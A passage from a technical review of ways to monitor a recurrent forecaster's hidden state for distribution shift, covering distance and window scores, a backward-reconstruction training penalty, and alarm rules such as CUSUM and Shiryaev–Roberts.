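An autoencoder does the same job with curved surfaces instead of flat ones, but this flexibility can be a drawback. *OOD-RL-Bench* warns that an autoencoder can reconstruct some unfamiliar inputs too well. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Time-Series Domain*, Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022) found that autoencoders trained on one set of time-series classes generally reconstructed series from other classes with little error.

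Nearest-neighbour scores assume nothing about the shape of the cloud. The operator keeps all n calibration states, and the score is the average distance to the closest k of them:

N(h) = (1/k) × (sum of ||h − h_i|| over the k nearest h_i)

Nearest-neighbour distance handles the seasonal ring because a state in the empty middle has no close neighbours. *Learning a Normal World Model for Few-Shot Boundary-Calibrated Abnormality Detection* (2026) notes that nearest-neighbour and Gaussian distances can be highly competitive when degradation shows up as a direct shift in state space. However, a single undetected fault in the calibration period gives every later fault of that kind a close neighbour. The choice of distance also matters. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) scores the internal states of robot-control models using the angle between vectors, which does not change if a state vector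 doubles in length.

One-class methods replace the stored states with a boundary. A one-class support vector machine keeps only the states that define the edge of the normal region. An isolation forest scores a state by how few random cuts separate it from the rest. Both need less computation than searching every past state, but they take more tuning, and a boundary fitted to little data can easily be too loose or too tight.

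### Comparing a recent window with a reference window

More seriously, scores computed from one state at a time miss changes in how often familiar states occur. If a drought that used to come once a decade becomes the usual weather, every dry state still has close neighbours in the calibration period, so no single day looks unusual. Detecting the change in frequency requires a window of days.

Zha, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Latent Manifold*, use such a window to detect drift in network traffic. Their intrusion detector is a feed-forward classifier, not a recurrent network. They freeze it, cluster its internal vectors for past traffic, and limit the distance from a cluster's centre to the mean distance plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The score for each cluster is the share of recent vectors beyond the limit divided by the share of past vectors beyond it.

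In four scenarios built from public data, the share of outliers rose sharply in at least one cluster. In the largest cluster of one scenario, it rose from 16% to 74%, a ratio of 4.6. The highest ratio, 297, depends on a single outlier among 2,696 past vectors, so a second one would have halved it. In a cluster with no past outliers, Zha and colleagues set the denominator to 1, so the ratio can't exceed 1 there even if every recent vector is an outlier. They treat any ratio above 1 as evidence of drift, but if nothing had changed, chance alone would put it above 1 about half the time. All four scenarios contained drift, so they don't show how often the method would raise a false alarm.

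Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two windows without clusters or limits. It uses a kernel, a function k(a, b) that is near 1 when two states are close and near 0 when they are far apart:

MMD² = mean k(r, r′) + mean k(s, s′) − 2 × mean k(r, s)

where r and r′ are states from the reference window, and s and s′ are states from the recent one. If the two windows come from the same distribution, states are as similar across windows as within them, and the result is close to zero. With the usual Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, it is zero only when the distributions are identical, so MMD can in principle detect a change in spread or frequency as well as in the mean. The operator stores the reference states and, each day, compares the newest state with all of them and with the rest of the recent window.

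The textbook test of the result shuffles the states between the two windows many times and counts how often the shuffled value is at least as large as the real one. This assumes the states are independent, which hidden states are far from being. In the linear unit with a rate of 0.9, a 60-day window estimates the mean only about as precisely as three independent days would, so shuffling will raise far too many alarms. Comparing a June window with a whole year's reference will raise more, because June always differs from the rest of the year. MMD also misses shifts that are short compared with the window, and it can miss a real difference if the kernel's width doesn't suit the data.

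### Path length

A much cheaper score adds up how far the state has travelled over the last w steps:

L_t = ||h_t − h_(t-1)|| + ||h_(t-1) − h_(t-2)|| + ... + ||h_(t-w+1) − h_(t-w)||

The operator stores only the mean and spread of this sum under normal conditions. In the linear unit, the state moves by a tenth of the innovation at each step, so the path length is the running total of absolute innovations divided by ten.

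The linear unit also shows that the score barely responds to changes in the mean or persistence of the inputs. If the input mean rises by 0.5, the first step after the shift is on average only 12% longer than usual, and the path length returns to normal as the state settles at its new level. If the correlation between successive inputs rises from 0 to 0.5, the state ranges more widely, but its path gets 5% shorter. The score is more sensitive to volatility. Doubling the standard deviation of the inputs doubles the path length for as long as the change lasts.

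Path length is a poor measure of how far the state ends up from where it started, because a state that moves back and forth travels a long path with little displacement. Chang used path length, the sum of the step lengths, as an upper bound on displacement. The bound always held in simulations, but it was typically 17 to 30 times too wide. The backward defect is closely related to path length because Chang's backward projector starts training as the identity function, so the defect initially equals the length of a single step.

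A forecaster's state may also not move smoothly under normal conditions. *From Observations to States* (2026) reports that accurate forecasting models often learn internal representations that are disordered in time. The state of such a model would follow a long, erratic path even without a shift, so only a large shift would stand out. The published score most similar to this one, from *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), tracks a language model's internal vector from layer to layer rather than from one time step to the next, so it provides no direct evidence about forecasters.

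### Unfamiliar cells and transitions

Another family of methods replaces the continuous state with a finite set of abstract states. *DeepCruiser* (2018) projects the states of a recurrent network onto a few principal components, groups nearby states into abstract states, and records which transitions between them occur. Its successor, DeepStellar, divides each component into equal intervals, so that every state falls into a cell of a grid. According to *LUNA* (2023), dividing hidden state space into equal intervals predates deep learning, and DeepStellar applied the idea to adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to inputs altered to mislead the network.

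To use the map as a monitor, an operator counts how often each transition occurred in the calibration period and scores today's by its rarity:

U_t = −log( c(i, j) / c(i) )

where c(i) is the number of times the state left cell i, and c(i, j) is the number of times it went from there to cell j. A transition that never occurred would have an infinite score, so in practice one adds a small constant to every count. This score can catch something that distance misses, such as a state that jumps from a typical January position to a typical July position overnight.

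*DeepSeer* (2023) names two limitations of the interval grid. New states can fall outside it, and the number of cells grows as m^k, for m intervals on each of k components. A state outside the grid is a problem for a tool meant to explain a network, but a useful warning for a monitor. The growth is a problem for both. Ten intervals on three components make 1,000 cells and a million possible transitions, while ten years of daily data contain only about 3,650 transitions, so ordinary weather would keep producing new ones. A coarser grid avoids this but misses any movement within a cell, and every grid ignores the components left out of it.

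Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues (2021), in *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation*, offer a way to avoid this growth. They also divide hidden features into intervals, but link the features in a Bayesian network, a set of probability tables in which each feature depends on features in the layer before. They propose flagging an individual input as an outlier if it hardly ever occurred in training, and flagging covariate shift if long-run behaviour departs from the tables. Their networks classify images and carry no state through time, but in a recurrent forecaster one could link successive days instead of successive layers. If each of three features depended only on its own interval the day before, 300 table entries would replace the million transitions, though the monitor would no longer detect unusual combinations of features.

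*DeepCover* (2024) trains a tree-based model on features of a map of clustered states to predict when the recurrent network will make an error. Such a prediction is closer to what an operator wants to know, but the model needs recorded errors to train on, and a new kind of shift may cause errors unlike any on record.

Computing time hardly matters when choosing among these scores. The table assumes a state of 1,024 numbers, ten years of daily calibration states, 50 PCA directions, a 60-day recent window, and a grid of ten intervals on three components.

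| Score | Numbers stored | Multiplications per step |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 530,000 | 1,050,000 |
| PCA reconstruction error | 52,000 | 52,000 |
| Nearest neighbours | 3,740,000 | 3,740,000 |
| MMD | 3,800,000 | 3,800,000 |
| Path length | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| Cells and transitions | up to 15,000 | 3,000 |

An LSTM of that size performs more than four million multiplications at each step just to update its state, so even the most demanding score takes less computation than one more step of the model. But storage can be a constraint, because separate nearest-neighbour records for 20,000 gauges would take about 300 gigabytes.

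### Tests on trained networks

In *TS-OOD*, Gungor, Rios and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison of such scores on time series. They used 13 public multichannel datasets, on subjects such as hand movements, epilepsy and road traffic. In each dataset they trained a network to recognise half of the classes and tested whether a score could separate new examples of those classes from examples of the other half. Because both halves came from the same dataset, a score couldn't succeed merely because the sensors differed. They repeated this with a convolutional ResNet, a transformer and a two-layer LSTM.

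Most of the scores, many of them designed for images, worked poorly. PCA reconstruction error and a one-class support vector machine, both applied to the network's internal features, worked best on all three architectures. Results were clearly worse on the LSTM than on the other two architectures, which is discouraging for monitoring a recurrent state.

It is uncertain how far these results carry over to forecasting, because all of these networks were classifiers. A classifier learns to gather its internal vectors into one cluster per class, and Gungor and colleagues fitted their best scores to each class separately. A forecaster has no classes, and nothing in its training pulls its states into clusters. The shifts also differ, since a new class of hand gesture is an abrupt change, while a river basin may dry out slowly. The LSTM may simply have been a weak classifier on small datasets, seven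 of which had fewer than 200 training examples even before half the classes were removed. With the ResNet, detection by feature modelling was much better on datasets where the network classified well (correlation 0.89). *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) evaluated nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores on two complete archives of time series, but it too relied on class labels, and its network was trained specifically for detection.

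A test on real forecasters gave weaker results. In *Forecasting the Past*, De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) trained a transformer to predict a road user's path over the next three seconds, leaving out left turns in one version, right turns in another and fast trajectories in a third. They then tested whether scores computed from the frozen model's latent vector could detect the omitted trajectories. A one-class support vector machine, an isolation forest and a density estimate reached AUROCs of 53% to 61% on turns, not far above chance, and 62% to 71% on fast trajectories.

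Their own score reached 70% to 79% on the same three tests. They leave the forecaster unchanged and train an extra decoder to predict the second half of the observed path from the first half. Because the second half has already been observed, the decoder's error can be computed immediately. The score is the size of that error's gradient at the decoder's last layer, which is roughly how strongly the network would have to adjust to fit the case. On a separate dataset with unfamiliar cities and weather, the gradient reached 71%, while the error itself was no better than chance at 51%. A frozen forecaster may therefore still provide information that simple distances fail to extract.

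*Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting under Future Uncertainty* (2025) describes a system that makes no forecast when an input's Mahalanobis distance from the training data is too large. The system measures this distance in the latent space of a separate autoencoder, not in the forecaster's hidden state.

*Modular Bayesian Foundation Models* (Toure, Pham and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the comparison section one called for, between a score on internal vectors and one on raw inputs. Each encoder has a probability distribution over its weights. Toure and colleagues draw several sets of weights, measure how much the internal representation of the same input varies between draws, and divide by the variation on the encoder's training data. A ratio above 1 suggests unfamiliar data. The method needs to store only one reference number for each encoder. The score on raw inputs compares eight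 input statistics, such as the mean, percentiles and autocorrelations.

They used both scores to choose which encoders should feed a forecast on seven new datasets. Forecast errors were similar, but the 90% prediction intervals contained the true value 89% of the time with the internal score and 82% with the input statistics. This is modest evidence for using internal representations to choose a model, but not for using them to raise an alarm. The method also needs an encoder with uncertain weights, which an ordinary forecaster does not have.

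Some foundation models rescale their inputs in a way that hides certain shifts from every score in this section. *Severe but Harmless* (Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye, 2026) studied two of them, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, which rescale their inputs by the mean and standard deviation of recent values before processing them. If every reading doubles, the rescaled window is unchanged, so the network's internal vectors are too, and no score computed from them can detect the change. An operator who wants to monitor a recurrent foundation model should find out whether it rescales its inputs this way and, if so, monitor the removed mean and standard deviation separately.

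Bishi and colleagues also tested whether larger shifts increase forecast error more. Across nine shifts in road traffic data, they found no positive relationship between the change in error and the distance between the raw readings before and after the shift. In San Diego, the shift to weekends had the smallest distance, yet it raised the error of Chronos-2 by 29% and that of TimesFM by 8%, with almost all of the increase on Saturdays. The shift to off-peak hours had the largest distance, yet the absolute error of both models fell by about a third. The relative error of Chronos-2 did rise, because there was so little traffic. Distance was no better a guide to error when they first rescaled the readings as the models do. These distances were between inputs, but a hidden-state score could have the same problem, since it also measures how unusual the data are and not how wrong the forecast will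 be.

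## Training the forecaster so that its state is easier to monitor

Chang changes how the forecaster is trained, whereas the scores in the previous section take a trained forecaster as it is. Chang adds a penalty that favours hidden states from which a small second network can reconstruct the previous hidden state. Once the forecaster is in service, the size of the reconstruction error is the monitoring score. The hope is that the hidden state changes in familiar ways while the data are familiar, so that an unusual error suggests unusual data.

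### The backward projector and its penalty

The second network is the backward projector, g. It takes one hidden state and returns an estimate of the previous one:

g(h) = h + W₂ ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are g's learned parameters. Because W₂ and b₂ start at zero, g at first returns today's state as its estimate of yesterday's, and training then adds a correction.

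The forecaster and the projector learn together from a single loss:

L = L_task + λ × (mean of ||h_t − g(h_(t+1))||²)

L_task is the ordinary forecast error, the mean is over the steps of a training sequence, and λ sets the weight on reconstruction error. Training can lower the second term by improving g or by changing the forecaster so that its states are easier to reconstruct. An operator could also improve g by fitting it to a finished forecaster, but making the states easier to reconstruct requires training the two together.

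Too strong a penalty would ruin the forecaster, because a state that never changes is easy to reconstruct but carries no information. Foo and Chang therefore keep λ at zero for the first five of 200 epochs (passes through the training data), so that the network starts learning to forecast before the penalty applies. They then set λ to 0.1 and lower it exponentially to 0.01 by the last epoch. In simulations, Chang also lowers λ during training, but uses a different formula and describes no warm-up.

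In use, all the weights stay fixed. Each day the operator updates the hidden state and computes the backward defect:

d_t = ||h_(t-1) − g(h_t)||

This is the training error shifted by one step, and computing it requires only the two latest states. In an LSTM, the projector uses only h_t, so the penalty does not directly constrain the cell state.

Researchers had previously penalised the movement of hidden states to improve predictions. Krueger and Memisevic (2015), in *Regularizing RNNs by Stabilizing Activations*, penalised changes in the length of the state vector from one step to the next. Merity, McCann and Socher (2017), in *Revisiting Activation Regularization for Language RNNs*, penalised the distance between successive states. Their penalty lowered an LSTM's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next word, from 78.4 to 74.1 on validation text. The backward penalty is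 almost the same as theirs while g still returns its input.

Chang does not compare the backward penalty with this simpler one. One possible advantage of the projector is that it allows predictable movement. If a river model's state moves around a ring once a year, the penalty of Merity and colleagues applies to every step. A projector can learn to map each state back to the previous day's, so the yearly cycle adds almost nothing to the backward penalty.

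### Running means and reverse martingales

The theory behind the penalty concerns reverse martingales. A martingale models a fair game, in which the expected next value equals the current one, whatever has happened so far. A reverse martingale has the same property backwards in time, so the expected previous value, given the current value and all later ones, equals the current one.

The running mean is the standard example. Suppose that rainfall over the first ten days of a record averaged 4 mm, and someone has to guess the average over the first nine. If the days are independent draws from one distribution, any of the ten values is equally likely to be the tenth. Removing one at random leaves the average unchanged in expectation, so the best guess is 4 mm. The running mean is also a very simple recurrent network:

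h_t = (1 − 1/t) h_(t-1) + (1/t) x_t

Each new value gets less weight than the one before, so the state converges to the true mean. This convergence is the law of large numbers, and one can prove it by showing that the running mean is a reverse martingale.

Chang's main theorem extends the argument to networks that only approximately have this property. Chang defines the drift as g(h_(t+1)) − h_(t+1), the correction that the projector makes. For the running mean, the right correction is zero. The theorem assumes contraction, and that h_(t+1) contains everything that later states could add to the best estimate of h_t. Under these assumptions, the hidden state converges if the expected drift and the projector's expected errors have a finite sum over all future steps.

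A working forecaster can hardly meet that condition, because its weights are fixed and new weather keeps arriving. If its state converged to some vector h*, f(h*, x) would have to equal h* for practically every input x, so the forecaster would have stopped responding to the weather.

The linear unit from section two, h_t = 0.9 h_(t-1) + 0.1 x_t, fails in this way. For independent inputs with mean zero, its best projector is g(h) = 0.9h, so the drift is a tenth of the state. The drift's average size is 0.018 at every step, so the sum of these sizes grows without limit. Chang concedes that when an average of this kind gives new data a constant weight, its state keeps moving even after the distribution of the state settles.

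The states of the simulated networks also seem to keep moving. With the penalty, the total defect was 9.2 over 50 steps, 18.5 over 100 and 34.1 over 200, an average of 0.17 to 0.19 a step. The theorem's condition is on the drift, not the defect, but the total defect would level off if the states were converging and the projector were accurate.

A monitor needs a defect that behaves consistently in normal times and differently after a harmful change, so convergence is also the wrong goal. The paper's closest result to this bounds the total defect over a series with several change points. The bound contains a term that grows with the size of each shift, but it is an upper bound, so a large shift could still leave the defect unchanged.

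### What the defect responds to

The linear unit shows which changes the defect can detect. Let the inputs again be independent draws with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Before taking the absolute value, the defect is

h_(t-1) − 0.9 h_t = 0.19 h_(t-1) − 0.09 x_t

Its standard deviation is 0.1, and today's input accounts for 81% of its variance. The projector does not receive that input, so it cannot undo the input's effect on the state.

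If the input mean rises by 0.5, the state settles at a new level of 0.5, and the signed defect then averages 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05, or half its standard deviation. The same shift moves the state by 2.2 of its own standard deviations. Subtracting the reconstruction therefore undoes the averaging that made the shift stand out. The benefit is that successive defects are independent in normal times, while successive states are strongly correlated. In any settled regime, however, this unit's signed defect has the same mean, spread and autocorrelation as a tenth of the raw input, so by those measures monitoring it has no advantage over monitoring the input.

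The published score is the absolute value of the defect, and dropping the sign makes the shift much harder to detect. In normal times the absolute defect averages 0.080 with a standard deviation of 0.060. After the shift it averages 0.090, a rise of only 0.16 standard deviations. If an operator averaged the daily scores, the shift would reach three standard errors after 36 days with the signed defect and after about 340 days with the absolute one.

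Changes in variability have a far larger effect. If the standard deviation of the inputs halves, the average absolute defect falls by 0.66 standard deviations, which amounts to three standard errors after 21 days. The table shows how much each average changes once the state has settled, measured in standard deviations of the score in normal times. The last row assumes that the inputs remain Gaussian.

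| Change in the inputs | Signed defect | Absolute defect |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rises by 0.5 | +0.50 | +0.16 |
| Standard deviation halves | 0 | −0.66 |
| Standard deviation doubles | 0 | +1.32 |
| Correlation between successive days rises from 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The score mainly measures variability, and it can fall when the input distribution shifts. The effects of two changes can also partly cancel. If a drought lowers the input mean by 0.5 and halves the spread, the absolute defect falls by 0.36 standard deviations, whereas halving the spread alone lowers it by 0.66.

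Whether a shift will raise or lower the defect is easy to get wrong. In their May paper, *Small-Area Precipitation Forecasting and Drought-Flood Early Warning*, Foo and Chang (2026) expected a persistent dry spell to raise the defect by making the state harder to reconstruct. By July, they expected the opposite, because dry weather is repetitive and therefore easier to reconstruct. The linear unit is consistent with the July prediction. But a low defect is an ambiguous warning, since a rain gauge stuck at one value would also make the inputs less variable.

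Shifts could be easier or harder to detect in a real forecaster than in the linear unit. A real forecaster's projector is nonlinear and has learned only from states that occurred in training. If a shift moves the state somewhere new, the projector may reconstruct it badly, producing a much larger defect than the linear calculation suggests. But a larger state adds noise. With 32 linear units receiving independent inputs, raising the mean of one input by 0.5 increases the squared length of the defect vector by only 0.03 of its standard deviation.

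The operator could avoid part of this loss by keeping the defect as a vector and applying the Mahalanobis distance to its recent average. In the linear unit, this would restore the full shift of 0.5.

### How much the penalty changes the state

Chang's simulations use Elman networks with 32 hidden units, sequences of 100 steps and 1,000 repetitions. In one, the inputs are independent and the target is the sine of the current input plus noise. In another, successive inputs have a correlation of 0.7, and the target is the current input plus noise. The penalty lowered the total defect by 43% with independent inputs and by 58% with correlated ones. The task loss rose by about 7% in both.

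The 7% rise in loss understates how much the penalty worsens the forecasts, because most of the loss comes from noise that no forecaster could predict, which has a variance of 0.01. With independent inputs, the loss rose from 0.0113 to 0.0121, so the avoidable part rose from 0.0013 to 0.0021, or by about 60%, though it is still small. With correlated inputs, the unpenalised network's loss was 0.0098, which is below the noise variance, so the figures may come from the training data.

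A more serious limitation is that neither target depends on earlier inputs. A network can do both tasks without memory, so the simulations don't show how much the penalty would reduce the accuracy of a river forecaster that has to retain information about last month's snow.

Chang also varied λ on the task with independent inputs:

| λ | Total defect | Task loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7 | 0.0113 |
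| 0.01 | 24.1 | 0.0114 |
| 0.1 | 18.5 | 0.0121 |
| 1 | 16.9 | 0.0178 |

Chang recommends 0.1, since increasing it to 1 lowers the defect by only another 9% and raises the loss by 47%. An operator who cares most about forecasts might prefer 0.01, which lowers the defect by 26% and raises the loss by about 1%.

When λ is zero, the loss doesn't train the projector. Unless it was trained separately, the projector in the first row still returns its input, and the baseline defect is just the length of each step. The 43% would then come from comparing a trained projector with an untrained one. This probably matters little, because the best projector in the linear unit has a mean squared error only 5% lower than that of a projector that returns its input. On rainfall data, Foo and Chang found that path length, which doesn't involve the projector, also fell by about half.

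A network could also lower its defect by shrinking every hidden state and enlarging the readout weights to compensate, which would not help a monitor. Chang's comparison with spectral normalisation suggests that this shrinkage is not the main effect. Spectral normalisation rescales a weight matrix to limit its norm, and so can enforce contraction. It cut the variance of the final hidden state by 38% but the total defect by only 9%. The backward penalty cut the variance by 6% and the defect by 43%. Using both cut the variance by 40% and the defect by 50%.

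The penalty therefore seems to make the state move less relative to its spread. In a linear unit with fixed variance, cutting the defect by 43% would mean raising the coefficient from 0.9 to about 0.97. The state would then take 22 steps instead of seven to move halfway to a new level, making it slower to respond but more sensitive to small shifts. If real networks respond similarly, the penalty changes what a monitor can detect as well as how steady its score looks. The simulations did not measure detection delay, so they can't show whether this change is an improvement.

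In a third simulation, the input mean moved from 0 to 1 after about 33 steps, and then to −0.5 after another 33. The penalised network's average defect was 0.287, compared with 0.191 in the simulation with independent inputs and no shifts. Chang attributes the difference to spikes at the change points, but the two simulations also had different targets. The networks had also trained on data that contained the shifts. Monitoring is harder in service, when a forecaster trained on stable data receives shifted data for the first time.

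### Intensive care, activity and the economy

Chang then applied the penalty to three public datasets. The first contains 8,000 intensive-care stays of 48 hours, with 12 vital signs and laboratory measurements, and the task is to predict death in hospital. The penalty barely changed accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.819 with it and 0.820 without it. Chang reports that the penalty made the hidden state stabilise after 21.6 hours on average instead of 34.7, and takes this to mean that doctors could trust the prediction sooner.

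However, the measure of stability is weak, because it records the first hour in which the state moves by 0.05 or less, even if the state makes a large jump in the next hour. A penalty that shortens the steps will almost automatically make that hour come earlier. By the same measure, a Kalman filter stabilised after 1.2 hours, yet it predicted worst of the four models, with an AUROC of 0.742. A direct test would compare the accuracy of predictions made at hour 22 with and without the penalty.

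The second dataset contains 10,299 short motion recordings from 30 people doing six activities. Accuracy was again nearly the same, at 81.8% with the penalty and 82.1% without. After a switch of activity, the penalised network's state was closer to its average for the new activity at all 128 steps. This could mean that the penalised network adapted faster, but its distances would also be smaller if its states were just more tightly packed. Dividing each network's distances by the usual spread of its states would have distinguished between these explanations.

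The third study is the closest to shift detection. Chang used 122 monthly series on the US economy from FRED-MD, covering 1959 to 2024, to forecast the next month's growth in industrial production. The mean squared error was 0.0419 for the ordinary network and 0.0111 for the penalised one. Chang credits the penalty with suppressing drift in the hidden state as the economy changed.

Reduced overfitting could also explain the improvement. A network with 122 inputs and only several hundred months of training data is likely to overfit, and the simpler penalty of Merity and colleagues also improved predictions on a small dataset. Comparing the method with that penalty, or with standard weight decay, would help distinguish the explanations.

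Both networks were also poor forecasters. A Bayesian vector autoregression, a standard linear model in macroeconomics, had an error of 0.0001. If the errors were calculated on monthly log growth, as the preprocessing implies, the penalised network typically missed by about 10 percentage points and the linear model by about one. Industrial production usually changes by less than 1% a month, so a constant forecast of zero growth would have easily beaten both networks. The poor forecasts matter even though Chang argues that the study was meant to test the defect as a diagnostic, not to win at forecasting. The case for monitoring a hidden state assumes that training has given it information relevant to the forecast, and these errors give little sign of that.

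The evidence for the diagnostic is a plot of the total defect over rolling 60-month windows, with recessions shaded. Chang reports that the total rose sharply at the start of every recession and declined in each recovery, although the network was not given the recession dates. This is the most suggestive result in the paper because those dates come from an independent source.

However, the figure is an incomplete test of an alarm. It has no alarm threshold, so it gives no false alarm rate or detection delay. Most of it also covers years on which the network trained. The first training period ends in 2008, and only the 2020 recession began after that. The figure also includes no other detector for comparison. Economic series tend to become more volatile in recessions, and the linear unit's defect rises with volatility, so a rolling standard deviation of the 122 inputs might have risen at the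 same times.

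## Turning the score into an alarm with a known false alarm rate

Any score computed from the hidden state varies from day to day, so some readings will be high even when nothing has changed. An alarm rule has to distinguish a lasting rise from this variation, and the operator needs to know how often it will give a false alarm. Sequential analysis, the branch of statistics for decisions made while data are still arriving, offers several such rules. Most assume that successive scores are independent, but hidden-state scores rarely are.

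### Why a limit on single readings fails

An operator can standardize the score using its mean and standard deviation under ordinary conditions. Suppose the result, z, is normally distributed and independent from day to day. The simplest rule raises an alarm whenever z exceeds a fixed limit.

A normal day exceeds a limit of 2.33 only 1% of the time, but over a year the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^365, or 97%, and the expected number is 3.7. The same limit would produce about 200 false alarms a day across the roughly 20,000 stations on ECMWF's public map.

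Raising the limit to 3.63 lowers the yearly chance of a false alarm to 5%, but it makes the rule slow to detect modest shifts. If the mean of z rises by one standard deviation, only about one day in 235 exceeds the limit, so the alarm takes nearly eight months on average. This is because the rule tests each reading separately, so a long run of moderately high readings doesn't trigger it.

Two numbers describe the trade-off. ARL0, the average run length to false alarm, is the mean time until a monitor alarms when nothing has changed. For independent readings, ARL0 is one divided by the daily false alarm probability, which gives 100 days for the limit of 2.33 and about 7,100 days for 3.63. Detection delay is the time from the true change to the alarm.

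ARL0 is only the average time to a false alarm. These times are roughly exponentially distributed, so a monitor with an ARL0 of 500 days has a 52% chance of a false alarm in its first year. Running one such monitor at each of 20,000 stations would produce about 40 false alarms a day.

### CUSUM

The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, dates from 1954 and adds up evidence from successive days:

S_t = max(0, S_(t-1) + z_t − k)

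The sum S_t starts at zero. Each day the operator adds the new reading z, subtracts an allowance k, and replaces any negative total with zero. The alarm goes off when S_t reaches a threshold h. In normal times z averages zero, so subtracting the allowance tends to bring the sum back down. In the invented series below, k is 0.5 and the mean of z rises from 0 to 1 on day 5.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
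|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 | −0.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 5.2 |

The alarm comes on day 11 if h is 4 and on day 12 if h is 5. No single reading exceeds 2.1, so none would have crossed even the loose limit of 2.33 during this shift.

The right value of k depends on the size of the shift. If z is normal and its mean rises by δ, each reading adds δ(z − δ/2) to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the standard measure of evidence for the shift. With k = δ/2, CUSUM sums this quantity divided by δ. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, notes that this choice gives the shortest delay for that shift among all charts with the same ARL0. The common choice of k = 1/2 therefore suits a shift of one standard deviation.

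After a shift of δ, the sum changes by δ − 0.5 a day on average. If the shift is smaller than half a standard deviation, the sum still drifts downward, and an alarm requires a chance run of high readings. The table shows the average number of readings before an alarm. The figures for single readings and for h = 5 come from JMP, a maker of statistical software.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Single readings beyond ±3 | CUSUM, h = 4 | CUSUM, h = 5 |
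|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ARL0) | 370 | 169 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 74 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 27 | 38 |
| 0.75 | 82 | 13 | 17 |
| 1 | 44 | 8.3 | 10.4 |

The column for h = 4 uses an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund. For a chart that covers one direction, with a = δ − k and b = h + 1.166,

average run length ≈ (e^(−2ab) + 2ab − 1) / (2a²)

For h = 5 it closely reproduces JMP's figures. The table's figures are all for two-sided monitoring, which covers both rises and falls. With no shift, the two sides produce false alarms equally often, so a one-sided chart has twice the ARL0, or about 930 readings for h = 5 and 340 for h = 4.

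In the linear unit, raising the input mean by 0.5 shifts the absolute backward defect by only 0.16 standard deviations, so a CUSUM with k = 1/2 would hardly respond. Halving the input spread lowers the defect by 0.66 standard deviations, which is just above k, so a CUSUM on −z gains 0.16 a day on average and takes about a month to reach 5.

### Shiryaev–Roberts and its weakness with skewed scores

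The Shiryaev–Roberts rule, from the 1960s, multiplies evidence instead of adding it:

R_t = (1 + R_(t-1)) Λ_t

R starts at zero, and Λ_t is the likelihood ratio for day t, or how many times more probable that day's reading is after the shift than before it. R_t expands into a sum with one term for each day on which the shift could have started. Each term is the product of the likelihood ratios from that day through day t. CUSUM in effect keeps only the largest of these products, on a logarithmic scale.

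The likelihood ratio requires the distribution of scores after the shift, which nobody knows in advance. In their May paper, Foo and Chang use a substitute:

Λ_t = exp(η z_t − ψ)

The paper sets η to 1 and counts any negative z as zero. The constant ψ is the logarithm of the average of exp(ηz) in normal times, which makes Λ average 1 when nothing has changed. For drought monitoring, the paper reports a threshold of 42.3, calibrated to an ARL0 of 500 days.

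A single reading can raise R to that threshold. If z is the positive part of a standard normal variable, ψ is 0.635. Starting from R = 0, exp(z − 0.635) must reach 42.3 to trigger an alarm, which requires a z of about 4.4. In practice, a reading of 3.6 is enough, because each quiet day replaces R with 0.53(1 + R) and R settles near 1.1.

Normally distributed scores would exceed 3.6 only about once in 19 years, but the defect is the length of a vector, and Foo and Chang describe its distribution as skewed to the right. For the linear unit's absolute defect, the same calculation gives a trigger of 4.0 standard deviations after a quiet spell, and readings reach that level about once in two years. If the upper tail is as heavy as that of an exponential distribution, exp(z) has no finite average, and any estimate of ψ depends mainly on the few largest readings in the calibration period.

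Kraevskiy and Prokhorov (2026) show in *Change Detection in Probability Flow ODE* that if Λ averages exactly 1 whatever has happened before, ARL0 exactly equals the threshold plus the mean overshoot, which is the average amount by which R exceeds the threshold when the alarm goes off. With a threshold of 42.3 and an ARL0 of 500, R would have to average 500 at the moment of a false alarm, so at least some false alarms would have to come from very large jumps in R. For independent normal scores and the exact likelihood ratio for a shift of one standard deviation, the threshold for the same ARL0 would be about 280.

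One remedy is to limit the evidence from any one reading. Kraevskiy and Prokhorov cap Λ at e^15, or about 3.3 million, mainly to stop numerical errors in the tail of an estimated distribution from producing huge ratios. To prevent alarms from a single reading, the cap must be well below the threshold, so a threshold of 42.3 would require a much lower cap.

CUSUM is less prone to this problem, and Foo and Chang switched to it in July. With h = 5 and k = 1/2, if the sum is at zero, a single reading must reach 5.5 to trigger an alarm. Their July drought monitor accumulates −z because it responds to a fall in the defect, so an unusually large defect pushes the sum back towards zero.

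### Betting against the absence of change

A different family of rules limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. These rules track the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets each day, at fair odds, that the data have changed. If nothing has changed, the gambler's wealth is a martingale. The gambler cannot go into debt, so by Doob's inequality the chance that the wealth ever reaches C is at most 1/C. A rule that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, however long monitoring continues.

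A conformal martingale is the running wealth from a series of bets on ranks. The operator measures how strange each new reading is and ranks it among the earlier ones, which gives a p-value between 0 and 1. If the order of the data carries no information, these p-values are independent and uniform. Multiplying the wealth by 0.5/√p after each reading is then a fair bet, because the factor averages 1. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5, and a p-value of 1 halves it.

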